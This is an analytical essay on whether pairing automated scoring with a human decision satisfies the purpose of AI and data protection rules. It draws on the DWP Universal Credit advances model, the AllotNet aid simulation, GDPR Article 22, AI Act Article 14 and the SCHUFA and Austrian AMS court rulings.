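# Automated Measurement and Human Decision: Does the Combination Satisfy the Purpose of AI Rules?

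## What the claim says and what it assumes

Public bodies and companies use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Laws in the EU and other jurisdictions limit how far software may make these decisions alone. Many organisations respond by having the software score, rank or flag each case and leaving the decision to a person. They often present this division of work as meeting the purpose of the rules as well as their wording.

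The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs one such arrangement. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover bills before their first payment arrives. DWP used to require every new claimant to attend an appointment where staff verified their circumstances. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public DWP record from December 2025, a machine-learning classifier now estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The employee does not see the estimate or know that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group to guard against human bias. Some other requests go through automatically. In 2024/25 the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion.

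### Measuring, deciding and the loop

Automated measurement is software output, such as DWP's fraud probability, that scores, ranks, classifies or flags a case without formally settling it. Human adjudication is the decision by which a person formally settles the case after seeing the measurement, though in DWP's version the employee receives only the referral, not the probability behind it. Both definitions specify formal settlement because a score with no formal effect can still all but settle a case, and the person who formally settles it may not have read it.

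A human in the loop is a person whose contribution is necessary before any decision takes effect. A human on the loop can stop or change a process that otherwise runs without them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch. If the officer who reviews grants is absent, an office that requires the officer's approval for each grant pays nobody, while an office that pays every grant after an hour unless the officer objects pays everyone. On Baum and Laux's definition, a mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop however routine the signing has become, so the label doesn't indicate how well the person does the job.

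A DWP employee rules on the requests that the model refers, but no human is involved in those that go through automatically. According to DWP's record, a human makes all payment decisions, which seems to mean only those on referred requests. The department is open about automation elsewhere. In *Social Security Benefits*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Western (2026) acknowledged that some areas use automated decisions and that people have a right to ask for a human to review them.

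### Efficiency and legitimacy

There are two different reasons to want a person at the end of the process. One is efficiency, which means making accurate decisions without taking too much time or money. The other is legitimacy, which gives the people subject to a decision reason to accept it as rightful, even when it goes against them.

DWP defends its model mostly on grounds of efficiency, reporting that it is around three times as effective at finding fraud risk as a random sample. A claimant who is refused an advance may instead want someone to have looked at her circumstances and to be able to tell her why. A better hit rate does not meet that need, and a patient hearing before an officer with poor judgement would not make the department better at finding fraud.

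Aid agencies face the same conflict. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) cites community-based targeting, in which local people choose the households that get help, as a method that trades accuracy for legitimacy.

Legitimacy also differs from perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a decision or procedure is rightful. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) reports that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they learn that a human takes part in the decision. This finding is about belief, since being told this would presumably raise trust whether or not the human did anything.

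EU lawmakers seem to have wanted several of these things at once. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto describe an assumption behind EU technology law that adding humans can provide safety, legitimacy and trust. They ask whether the benchmark for human involvement should be decision quality and error rates or "something else entirely". The choice determines what evidence would count, because error rates can show whether an arrangement is accurate but not whether a refused claimant has reason to accept the result.

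### The argument

The claim is that automated measurement followed by a human decision satisfies the purpose of AI rules. Written out as an argument, it needs four premises:

1. The rules restrict decisions that machines make alone, and do not restrict measurement by machines.
2. Measuring can be separated from deciding.
3. The person who decides really exercises judgement.
4. A decision made in this way supplies what the rules exist to secure.

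### Who makes the claim

Mark Nowak gives an unusually explicit version of the claim in his humanitarian aid project. AllotNet is a model for choosing which households get help first when the budget cannot cover everyone. Official aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, and Nowak argues that people cannot be ranked by hand at this scale. He describes the division of labour as "machine executes, human judges", and his main rule is that the system "may build a queue for human review" but may not itself reject anyone.

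The software uses a household's intake questionnaire to score the household on seven criteria. It then predicts how the household would respond to each of up to 81 assistance plans, which vary in size, frequency, duration and form (cash, vouchers or food). A planner picks the plans with the most predicted welfare per dollar until the money runs out, and these plans form the queue. A person sets the weights on the criteria and judges the cases, and can veto or ask why the software scored a household as it did.

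Nowak treats the ban on machine rejection as a hard constraint because of earlier failures in automated welfare, including Australia's Robodebt debt-recovery scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The legal half of his claim is that profiling used only for queuing is the configuration that the EU's data protection and AI laws contemplate. He does not claim that human oversight cures algorithmic harm, and he accepts that oversight policies often fail in practice. The project is self-funded. Nowak has trained the model only on simulated people, so nobody has yet observed how the rule works in an aid office.

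Public bodies tend to make the claim more briefly, often in reply to criticism. In its record, DWP states that "there is always a human intervention and decision" and calls this the "ultimate safeguard". PublicTechnology's *DWP amends personal data guidance to reflect use of ‘automated processing’* (2023) reports that when journalists asked about the changes, the department pointed them to a policy that a final decision to determine or deny a payment "always involves a human agent". A DWP spokesperson also told Big Issue that a member of staff would always make the final decision on fraud or error.

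Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reported that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, and that DWP had itself assessed the model as less effective than expected and in need of retraining. The department's response, the most recent of these replies, included the sentence "Real people always make the final call".

Companies use similar language. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight, usually a "human in the loop", as one of the assurances that AI developers most often propose. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that organisations using automated decision-making systems may come to believe that a decision is not automated as long as a human makes the final one. The EDPS lists this belief as a flawed assumption.

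Most of these statements are about who acts last. They leave open what the software has already determined by then and what the person's decision is supposed to achieve.

### What would make each premise false

Premise 1 would be false if some rule restricted the measurement itself or attached duties to it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes the premise plausible because it restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". The premise is harder to defend under the EU AI Act, which imposes special duties for high-risk systems, including software that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits.

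Premise 2 would be false if the measurement had already settled something that matters before the person took over. This could happen while the score is being produced because, as the EDPS points out, a recommendation usually rests on a series of earlier automated steps, including a judgement about which data are relevant. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hiring system that transcribes applicants' speech before evaluating them. If the transcription makes more errors for some applicants, the system evaluates those applicants from a less accurate record of what they said.

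It could also happen through selection. Trendall reports that DWP's model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, while staff rejected both groups at equivalent rates after referral. Among requests that the model flagged and staff then approved, the median payment came one day later than for automatic approvals. DWP does not regard that as an undue delay, and a day is not long, but the delay falls on people whose requests staff approved.

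AllotNet shows a larger effect, though only in simulation. With 400,000 simulated households and a budget of $12 million, the planner produced plans for 109,650. Of the 1,000 households with the highest need scores, only 384 received one. The other 616 had almost the same scores and slightly deeper poverty, but their basic monthly needs cost more, with a median of about $163 against $105 for those with a plan. The formula gives closing the same relative gap equal weight in a household of two and a household of eight, but the cost rises with household size, so the planner favours small families.

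Nowak's rule holds for all 616 because the software rejected none of them, though it also proposed nothing for them. An officer who worked down the queue, believing that it ranked households by need, could pass over large families without deciding to. Nowak writes that the reviewer must understand what the queue's order represents, and that a programme might need an explicit equity constraint. So the separation between automated measurement and human decision might hold if officers looked beyond the queue, but would seem rather weak if they did not. The EU's highest court held in the related SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

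Premise 3 would be false if the person rubber-stamped outputs, approving them without exercising judgement on the case. She might lack the time or authority to exercise it, or she might trust the machine too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Unlike premise 1, premise 3 is a factual claim about a particular office, and it could be true in a quiet month and false in a busy one. DWP's design removes one cause of rubber-stamping because the employee never sees the model's number and so cannot defer to it, but the design does not show outsiders how thoroughly she looks. The department has disclosed that staff rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, but it withholds the frequency and scale of the model's use from its public record, which therefore does not show the rate at which staff and model disagree.

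Premise 4 would be false if the rules exist to secure something that even careful human judgement fails to provide. If their purpose is accuracy, the premise fails wherever a conscientious reviewer using the score makes more mistakes than the software would have made alone. If their purpose is legitimacy, it fails wherever the reviewer judges well but cannot explain to the person affected what happened. In that case premises 3 and 4 can conflict, as DWP's arrangement shows. Hiding the model's role protects the employee's independence, which supports premise 3, but it also prevents her from explaining to a claimant why the department singled out the request.

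If a premise were false, the organisation could no longer rely on the human decision to show that the arrangement meets the purpose of the rules, and would need to show this another way. The false premise would not make the arrangement unlawful or harmful.

### Letter and spirit

An organisation can follow the wording of a rule even when some of these premises are false. A workshop scenario in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) illustrates this. An automated system has graded a set of university tests, and the examination regulations require a person to check the grading. According to the participants' instructions, checking should be faster than grading everything by hand.

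A teaching assistant with 200 scripts and one afternoon might open each script, see that the mark looks plausible, and sign. He would comply with the regulation and lie to nobody. But the university presumably wanted someone to make sure that a student with an unusual correct answer got her marks, and to be able to tell a failing student where she went wrong. The assistant could do neither. The reason for using the software was to save time, and he would save it by skipping the reading that the check was meant to involve.

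The gap opens because rules and audits tend to settle for a signature, which is easier to observe than judgement. Some legal wording makes this worse. Wilson and colleagues argue that when a law exempts systems in which a human plays a role, developers have an incentive to describe a human role without specifying what it is. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the AI Act's oversight article as stricter, requiring a human who can override the system and not merely one who is present.

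However, even a demanding rule can be reduced to a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, suggest that such a list might include whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. They also describe an alternative, which is to observe overseers at work and record whether they detect and override bad outputs. For the exam scripts, that would mean finding out how many of the system's wrong marks the assistant catches.

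## What the rules ask of the human, and for what purpose

The objection to the teaching assistant who signs exam scripts unread depends on what the university meant the check to achieve. Likewise, anyone who argues that an arrangement satisfies or fails the purpose of AI rules has to establish what that purpose is, without relying only on their own preferences. Lawyers have settled methods for doing this.

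### How lawyers establish a purpose

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out how to interpret treaties. An interpreter must give a treaty's words their ordinary meaning in context and "in the light of its object and purpose". Interpreters consider these elements together, so the purpose helps them choose among meanings the words can bear. They look for the purpose in the treaty's own text, including the preamble. Article 32 lets them consult the negotiating records to confirm a reading, or to settle one when the text is obscure or leads to an absurd result.

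The EU Court of Justice reads EU legislation in much the same way. In *Van Gend en Loos* (1963), one of its founding judgments, it considered "the spirit, the general scheme and the wording" of the provision. Today it usually says that a judge must consider a provision's wording, its context and the objectives of the law it belongs to. Those objectives appear in the articles that state the law's aims and in its recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Recitals guide interpretation, but the Court has held that they have no binding force of their own and cannot justify departing from an article.

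Suppose a benefits office uses software to refuse applications, and an employee clicks "confirm" on batches of 500. On the most literal reading, these decisions are not "based solely on automated processing", because a person took part. But if the provision exists to protect people from serious decisions that nobody has considered, the click does not protect them. The word "solely" allows either reading, so the provision's purpose can be used to choose between them. The purpose could not justify reading the same sentence as a ban on all credit scoring, because that would leave the words "decision" and "solely" without any effect.

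### Decisions that need a human

Rules about humans and AI impose three kinds of duty. A presence duty forbids certain decisions unless a human takes part. An effectiveness duty requires that people be able to oversee a system properly, whether or not they make the individual decisions. An appeal duty lets software decide but gives the person affected access to a human afterwards. Premise 1 of the claim, that the rules restrict decisions made by machines alone but not measurement, fits some of these duties much better than others.

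The best-known presence duty is in Article 22 of the GDPR, which binds public bodies and companies across the EU. It gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that the article is worded as a right but works as a general prohibition. An organisation must therefore involve a human before making such a decision, even if nobody complains. The prohibition does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it.

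Europe's data protection regulators adopted guidelines on Article 22 in 2017 and revised them in 2018. The guidelines cover the case of an employee who only clicks "confirm". In them, the regulators warn organisations against "fabricating human involvement" and require more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the regulators who wrote them also enforce the GDPR, so an organisation that ignores them takes a risk.

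Premise 1 is most plausible for Article 22, because the article is about decisions and an organisation can avoid its prohibition by having a human decide. Under the guidelines, however, a decision still legally counts as the machine's alone if the human reviews it only as a formality. Under Article 22, premise 1 therefore holds only if premise 3 does too, meaning that the person really exercises judgement.

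The rest of the GDPR still applies to the scoring when a human makes the final decision. Levitina points out that its general principles cover partly automated processing. These include fairness, accuracy and the duty to use no more data than the purpose requires.

She also identifies an incentive for organisations to class their decision processes as human, which works against the people affected. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. An organisation that classes its process as human can conclude that this duty does not apply. Applicants may then never learn that software scored them, which makes it hard for them to find out whether the human involvement was real.

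The GDPR's stated purpose is to protect people's fundamental rights and freedoms, particularly their right to the protection of personal data. Recital 71, which explains Article 22, is more specific and includes both reasons for wanting a human. It calls for measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, which concern the outcome. It also lists a chance to express one's point of view, an explanation of the decision and a right to challenge it, which matter to legitimacy even when the decision was correct.

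Convention 108+, the modernised version of the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, leans further towards legitimacy. It binds only states that have ratified it. Article 9 gives individuals a right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having [their] views taken into consideration". According to the explanatory report, a person should be able to argue, for instance, that the data are inaccurate or that a profile does not suit their situation. The preamble refers to human dignity and personal autonomy.

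A human review that does not hear from the applicant could therefore meet the wording of Article 9 but miss its purpose. If an officer carefully reads a file and refuses a loan, the decision is not solely automated, so the article's rule on solely automated decisions does not apply. But the applicant has had no chance to say that the file confuses her with her sister. Article 9 also gives people a right to know the reasoning behind data processing when its results are applied to them, whether or not a human made the decision. The explanatory report uses credit scoring as its example. As of mid-2025, the treaty still lacked the 38 ratifications it needed to enter into force, and the 1981 treaty, which remains in force, has no equivalent right.

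### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, set out the proposed wording with its own edits in its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (February 2026). The proposal would have replaced the right "not to be subject" to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which an organisation may make them. The three grounds for allowing such decisions would have stayed the same, so the change was partly one of tone, but it would have presented automation as allowed under conditions instead of prohibited with exceptions.

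The change to the contract ground went further. At present an organisation that relies on this ground must show that full automation is "necessary", and a regulator can object that a less intrusive method, such as a human decision, would have worked. The proposal would have ruled out that objection by allowing automation "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The accompanying recital called for the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, which left human decisions out of the comparison.

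European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, opposed the change. Its policy officer Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal told Vorniceanu (2026, *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*) that automation could become legally justified simply because the business model depends on it. A lender could promise a decision in ten seconds and then argue that only software can keep the promise. The proposal left Article 22(3) unchanged, so the borrower could still have demanded human intervention afterwards. In effect, the proposal would have replaced the duty to involve a human in the decision with a duty to provide one on appeal in many consumer contracts.

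The member states drew back from the changes to Article 22, although accounts of how far differ. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the changes to the article's structure appeared to be gone from the first compromise text. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* also said the weakening was gone. A later compromise, dated 21 May, brought some of the weakening back. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) reports that this text kept the broader rewrite but restored the "right not to be subject" and moved the point about contracts into Recital 38.

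Barczentewicz, whose institute had argued for the wider reform package, regrets the move because recitals are not binding. But a recital can still influence how judges read "necessary" under the Court's method of interpretation, so some of the loosening would remain. He also objects that the May text leaves the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, to specify the criteria for profiling decisions. This seems less new than he suggests, since Article 70 of the GDPR already gives the Board a very similar task.

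The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the changes on personal data, research, cookies and breach notifications but does not cover Article 22, so it is unclear whether the May wording survived. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed their own position. The existing Article 22 therefore remains the law.

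### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The AI Act, also binding EU law, instead imposes an effectiveness duty in Article 14. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use, and must supply each system in a form that enables the overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The wording below follows the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended Act. The example is an officer at a benefits office in an EU country who decides applications after seeing an eligibility score.

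Point (a) requires that the officer be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. She would need to know, for example, that the score is less reliable for self-employed people with irregular incomes. Someone would also have to give her figures across cases, because an officer who handled one case at a time might never notice if refusals of one group doubled after a software update.

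Under point (b), the human overseer must be able to remain aware of automation bias. The text specifically mentions systems that "provide information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". This is the division of labour that is claimed to satisfy the purpose of the rules. The Act attaches a special warning to it, and having a human decide does not remove the other duties. However, point (b) requires only awareness, and an officer can know about automation bias and still defer to the score. It is also hard to see how a regulator would enforce a duty about someone's state of mind.

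Point (c) concerns interpretation. If the officer sees "0.7", she has to know whether it is the probability that the applicant is eligible, a rank among this week's applicants or the software's confidence. Misreading the number can decide a case, as misreading the queue could for large families in Nowak's simulation.

Point (d) contains the power people usually mean by human oversight. The officer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This power must be available in each individual case, so a general right to complain about the software would not be enough. It also includes setting the score aside and deciding from the file alone. An office could undermine the power without abolishing it, for example by requiring a written justification and a manager's signature for each override but only one click to agree.

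Lastly, point (e) requires that overseers can intervene in the system's operation or halt it "in a safe state". A safe state is harder to define for a benefits office than for a machine tool, because halting the software may also halt the payments. This power makes a person what Baum and Laux call a switch rather than a gate, and it suits a manager who watches the whole process better than an officer handling a single file.

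Schwemer and Koivisto object in Verfassungsblog that Article 14 presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in the people who must monitor, detect, interpret and intervene. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" softens the requirement a little, and an organisation can divide the five capabilities among several people, but they are still a lot to expect of a caseworker with a daily quota.

Article 14 mostly addresses the provider, who can make oversight possible but cannot ensure that it happens. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Recital 73 repeats the first three requirements and adds that systems should, as appropriate, include mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". If an office gave the officer a good interface but no training, the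 office would be in breach even though the provider had complied.

Neither article requires the overseer to decide each case. The drafters could write such a requirement, and did so in Article 14(5) for remote biometric identification, in which software matches a person's face or other features against a database. A deployer may act on a match only if at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with a possible exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The Act has no such rule for credit, hiring or benefits. Having a human decide every case in these areas therefore exceeds what Article 14 requires in that respect, but may fall far short of it in others.

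The AI Act does not apply in the UK, but DWP's model is a useful test of its oversight rules. Suppose an EU office had a high-risk system and, like DWP, hid the model from its employee. The employee would still decide every referred request, but could not interpret the model's output or choose to disregard it, so the office would have to assign oversight to someone else. Article 14 allows this, so the person who decides the requests need not be the person who oversees the system.

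These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported in April that the Commission had proposed a delay with a conditional mechanism, but Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates. The amendments were adopted on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law, and came into force on 27 July. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring, credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, an organisation that cites Article 14 to defend its arrangement can show only that it is preparing to comply.

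### What the AI Act says oversight is for

Under Article 14(2) of the Act, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights", particularly risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which include duties on data quality, testing and accuracy. Oversight is therefore partly a remedy for the risks that remain after the provider has made the measurement as good as it can, and a provider could not use the officer as an excuse to ship a carelessly built model.

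Health and safety are about outcomes, but fundamental rights are only partly about them. The right not to suffer discrimination mostly concerns who gets what, while the rights to good administration and an effective remedy concern how an authority treats people and whether they can challenge its decisions. Recital 48 lists all three, along with human dignity, among the rights that high-risk systems can affect. So the phrase "health, safety or fundamental rights" in Article 14(2) covers both the accuracy needed for efficiency and at least part of what legitimacy requires.

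Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, observe that much of the literature ties human oversight to autonomy, people's ability to govern their own lives, but that Article 14 does not mention autonomy. Recital 27 comes closer by recalling earlier EU ethics guidelines, under which AI should respect human dignity and personal autonomy and remain under appropriate human control. A judge could cite this to support a generous reading of Article 14, though it would be weak support for a new right.

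Corrêa and colleagues find three other reasons for oversight in the literature and ask how far the Act serves them. The first is correcting errors and bias. For instance, software that analyses airline passengers' records produces only probabilities, so police officers review its results before investigating anyone further. The second is accountability, since a court can hold a person liable but not software. The third is empathy. A teacher who talks to a failing student may learn that the student cares for siblings at home, and offer a later deadline.

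They conclude that the Act supports these aims only in part. The gaps they list include the lack of rules on how long oversight should last and on oversight at the level of the organisation. Accountability is a particular weakness because the Act assigns duties but does not itself determine who compensates the victim of a bad decision. Their point about empathy also shows a limit of the five capabilities. All five concern the benefits officer's relationship with the system, so she could have them without ever speaking to an applicant.

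The Act also has a commercial purpose. Article 1 lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its aims, alongside a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. An organisation might try to promote uptake by making people feel that a human is in charge, but the two aims together give little support to the idea that such reassurance is enough.

### A human on appeal

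Where the GDPR permits a fully automated decision for a contract or with consent, Article 22(3) gives people at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act lets an online platform use software to remove a post, but suitably qualified staff must supervise how the platform handles the user's complaint. Schwemer and Koivisto note that this implies a platform may automate everything before the review. They also doubt that a review can repair harm that an automated removal has already caused.

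Appeal duties mainly serve legitimacy because they centre on the person's objection. They can also correct errors, but only those that someone notices and has the energy to contest, and a family with no money for food may not be able to wait for a review. Having a human decide every case does not automatically satisfy an appeal duty. The applicant who was mistaken for her sister in her file needs someone to hear her objection after the refusal, even if a careful officer made the decision.

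Levitina points out that Article 22(3) does not specify whether a person's objection may go to another automated system. She argues that the final arbiter could not logically be automated too, and so must be human. The right to human intervention in the same paragraph supports her argument. So does the purpose of the provision, since a person whose objection went to a second program would still have only an automated decision.

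### Principles with less legal force

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it and aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 7 protects "human dignity and individual autonomy", and Article 8 requires adequate transparency and oversight. Article 15 adds effective procedural guarantees where a system significantly affects people's enjoyment of human rights, and the explanatory report gives human review before or after a decision as an example. The treaty therefore combines an effectiveness duty with something close to an appeal duty, but leaves the details to each state.

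The treaty's article on remedies bears most directly on premise 1. It requires that people receive enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" an AI system. A score that an officer takes seriously substantially informs her decision, so the protection covers measurement even when a human decides. The treaty enters into force once five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Signing alone does not oblige a state to carry out the treaty's duties. The EU, the UK, the United States, Canada and Japan were among the signatories by mid-2025, but none had ratified it. The Council of Europe's treaty register lists any ratifications since then.

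The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes non-binding AI Principles (2019, revised in 2024). The principles advise AI developers and users to adopt safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". The OECD's stated concerns include safety, human rights, dignity and accountability. The principles also advise giving people who are adversely affected by an AI system enough information to challenge its output, a term that covers scores as well as final decisions.

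UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) does not bind states either, but it is the most explicit about responsibility. It accepts that people may cede control to AI in limited contexts for efficacy. However, "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability", and as a rule people should not cede life and death decisions. The Recommendation also calls for oversight by the public as well as by individuals. Citizens would learn rather little about how a welfare model treats the population from a signature on each file, so the arrangement in the claim does not address public oversight.

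### Four other definitions of involvement

Lawmakers outside the EU disagree about how much a human must do. The UK tried to define real human involvement in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, as did California's privacy regulator in the regulations on automated decision-making technology it completed that year. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments but not companies. South Korea's relevant statutes are the Personal Information Protection Act and the AI Basic Act, the latter in effect since January 2026.

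| Jurisdiction | What counts as enough human involvement | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| UK | "Meaningful" involvement in taking the decision, considering among other things how far profiling produced it | The rules on solely automated decisions no longer apply |
| Canada (federal) | At the two higher impact levels, a human makes the final decision | The department meets one duty, and its other duties remain |
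| California | The person can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | The technology falls outside the regulations' definition of automated decision-making |
| South Korea | Neither statute sets a detailed test: data protection rights cover "completely" automated decisions, and the AI Basic Act requires human management and supervision of high-impact AI | Involvement removes the data protection rights, but is only one of several duties under the AI Basic Act |

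California's test is the most concrete. An officer who knows what the score means but looks at nothing else would fail it. The UK test leaves more to judgement, although ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The UK has also relaxed its requirement for human involvement. Organisations there may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. The main remaining restriction is on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

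The last column matters most for the claim. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the UK Act, the Californian regulations and the Korean data protection statute, human involvement can take a decision outside the rules. An organisation governed only by these laws could accept premise 1 on the condition that the involvement is real. Under the AI Act, the Canadian directive and Korea's AI Basic Act, human involvement is one duty among several, and performing it does not remove the others. The Canadian directive defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, so a department cannot avoid the directive by calling its software an assistant.

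The stated purposes differ too. Canada's directive seeks more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable decisions, an aim that mostly concerns outcomes. Korea's AI Basic Act lists people's rights and dignity alongside trust and national competitiveness. California's regulations implement a consumer privacy law and aim to give people control over their information, while the British safeguards give people a way to respond to a decision. The same human sign-off could serve Canada's aims well if the officer caught errors, but still do little for British applicants who wanted to give their side.

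### Rules that reach the measurement itself

Premise 1 is false as a general statement about AI rules. The clearest counterexamples, apart from the AI Act's effectiveness duty, are in Article 5 of the Act, which has banned some measurements outright since February 2025. An employer may not use AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The scoring would still be unlawful if a thoughtful manager read each emotion score and made every decision herself. Article 5 also bans certain kinds of social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour or character and treats them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did.

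Another ban in Article 5 is closer to the case of automated measurement combined with human decision. It forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. It permits software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, but only if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. The human therefore needs evidence of her own, and signing off on the prediction would not be enough.

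For the high-risk uses it permits, the Act imposes some duties toward the person affected. It exempts certain systems that only do preparatory work from the high-risk category, and court rulings on scores further complicate the boundary. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a significant adverse decision that the deployer based on the system's output, including the system's role in the decision. An office that hid the model from its caseworker, as DWP does, would need someone else to provide that explanation.

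## When a score is already a decision

A human decision keeps an organisation outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if premise 2 is true and measuring is separate from deciding. Companies used to take that separation for granted. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, describes a common understanding that a credit decision fell outside Article 22 if a person took the final step, even if the decision relied heavily on an automated score. The EU's highest court contradicted that understanding in December 2023.

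### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely a person is to repay. In July 2018 a woman identified in court papers as OQ applied to TeamBank for a loan of €5,000. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that SCHUFA scored her at 85.96 per cent, which the bank treated as "significantly increased to high risk". The bank refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments.

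OQ asked the agency about the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information to its business partners, who made the actual decisions. This is the split between measurement and decision that the claim describes, here across two companies. Hesse's data protection authority sided with SCHUFA, and OQ appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked for a ruling on whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

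In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that "decision", which the GDPR does not define, is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that scoring by SCHUFA, the agency in the case, was automated profiling. The Court also considered the score's effect on people significant, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

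The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation of the logic behind her score. The bank might have owed her one but could not have given it, because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Treating the score as mere preparation would also have let companies circumvent Article 22.

Under the ruling, an agency whose credit scores carry this much weight can still issue them, but it needs one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as a national law that authorises the scoring and provides safeguards.

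Noguera writes that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse OQ, but the judgment mentions no employee. The Court did not discuss how much a person at the bank would have had to do for the score to count as mere information, and this is the most important question for the claim that the case left open.

### An adviser with the final say

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court addressed the point two weeks later. The country's public employment service, AMS, had built software to calculate how likely a jobseeker was to work a certain number of days within a certain period. It used ten kinds of data, including age group, gender, health, care duties and previous career. The result placed each jobseeker in a group with high, medium or low prospects. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) explain in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* that AMS wanted its advisers to concentrate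 on the middle group. It expected people with high prospects to find work by themselves, and people with very low prospects to gain little from help.

The data protection authority banned the system in 2020, effective from the day its use was to become compulsory. A federal court lifted the ban because advisers would discuss the result with the jobseeker and have the final say. The Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that judgment. It pointed out that the lender had the final say in the SCHUFA case too. If the score largely determined a jobseeker's group, separating the calculation from the decision, perhaps only formally, would not take the score outside Article 22.

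The Austrian court extended the SCHUFA ruling by reading Article 22 as able to cover an office that scores its own applicants. SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, which is why neither could be relied on to explain the score. AMS both produced and used its score, so this gap in explanation did not exist. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, had suggested that there might be room to treat situations without the gap differently, but the court applied the test anyway.

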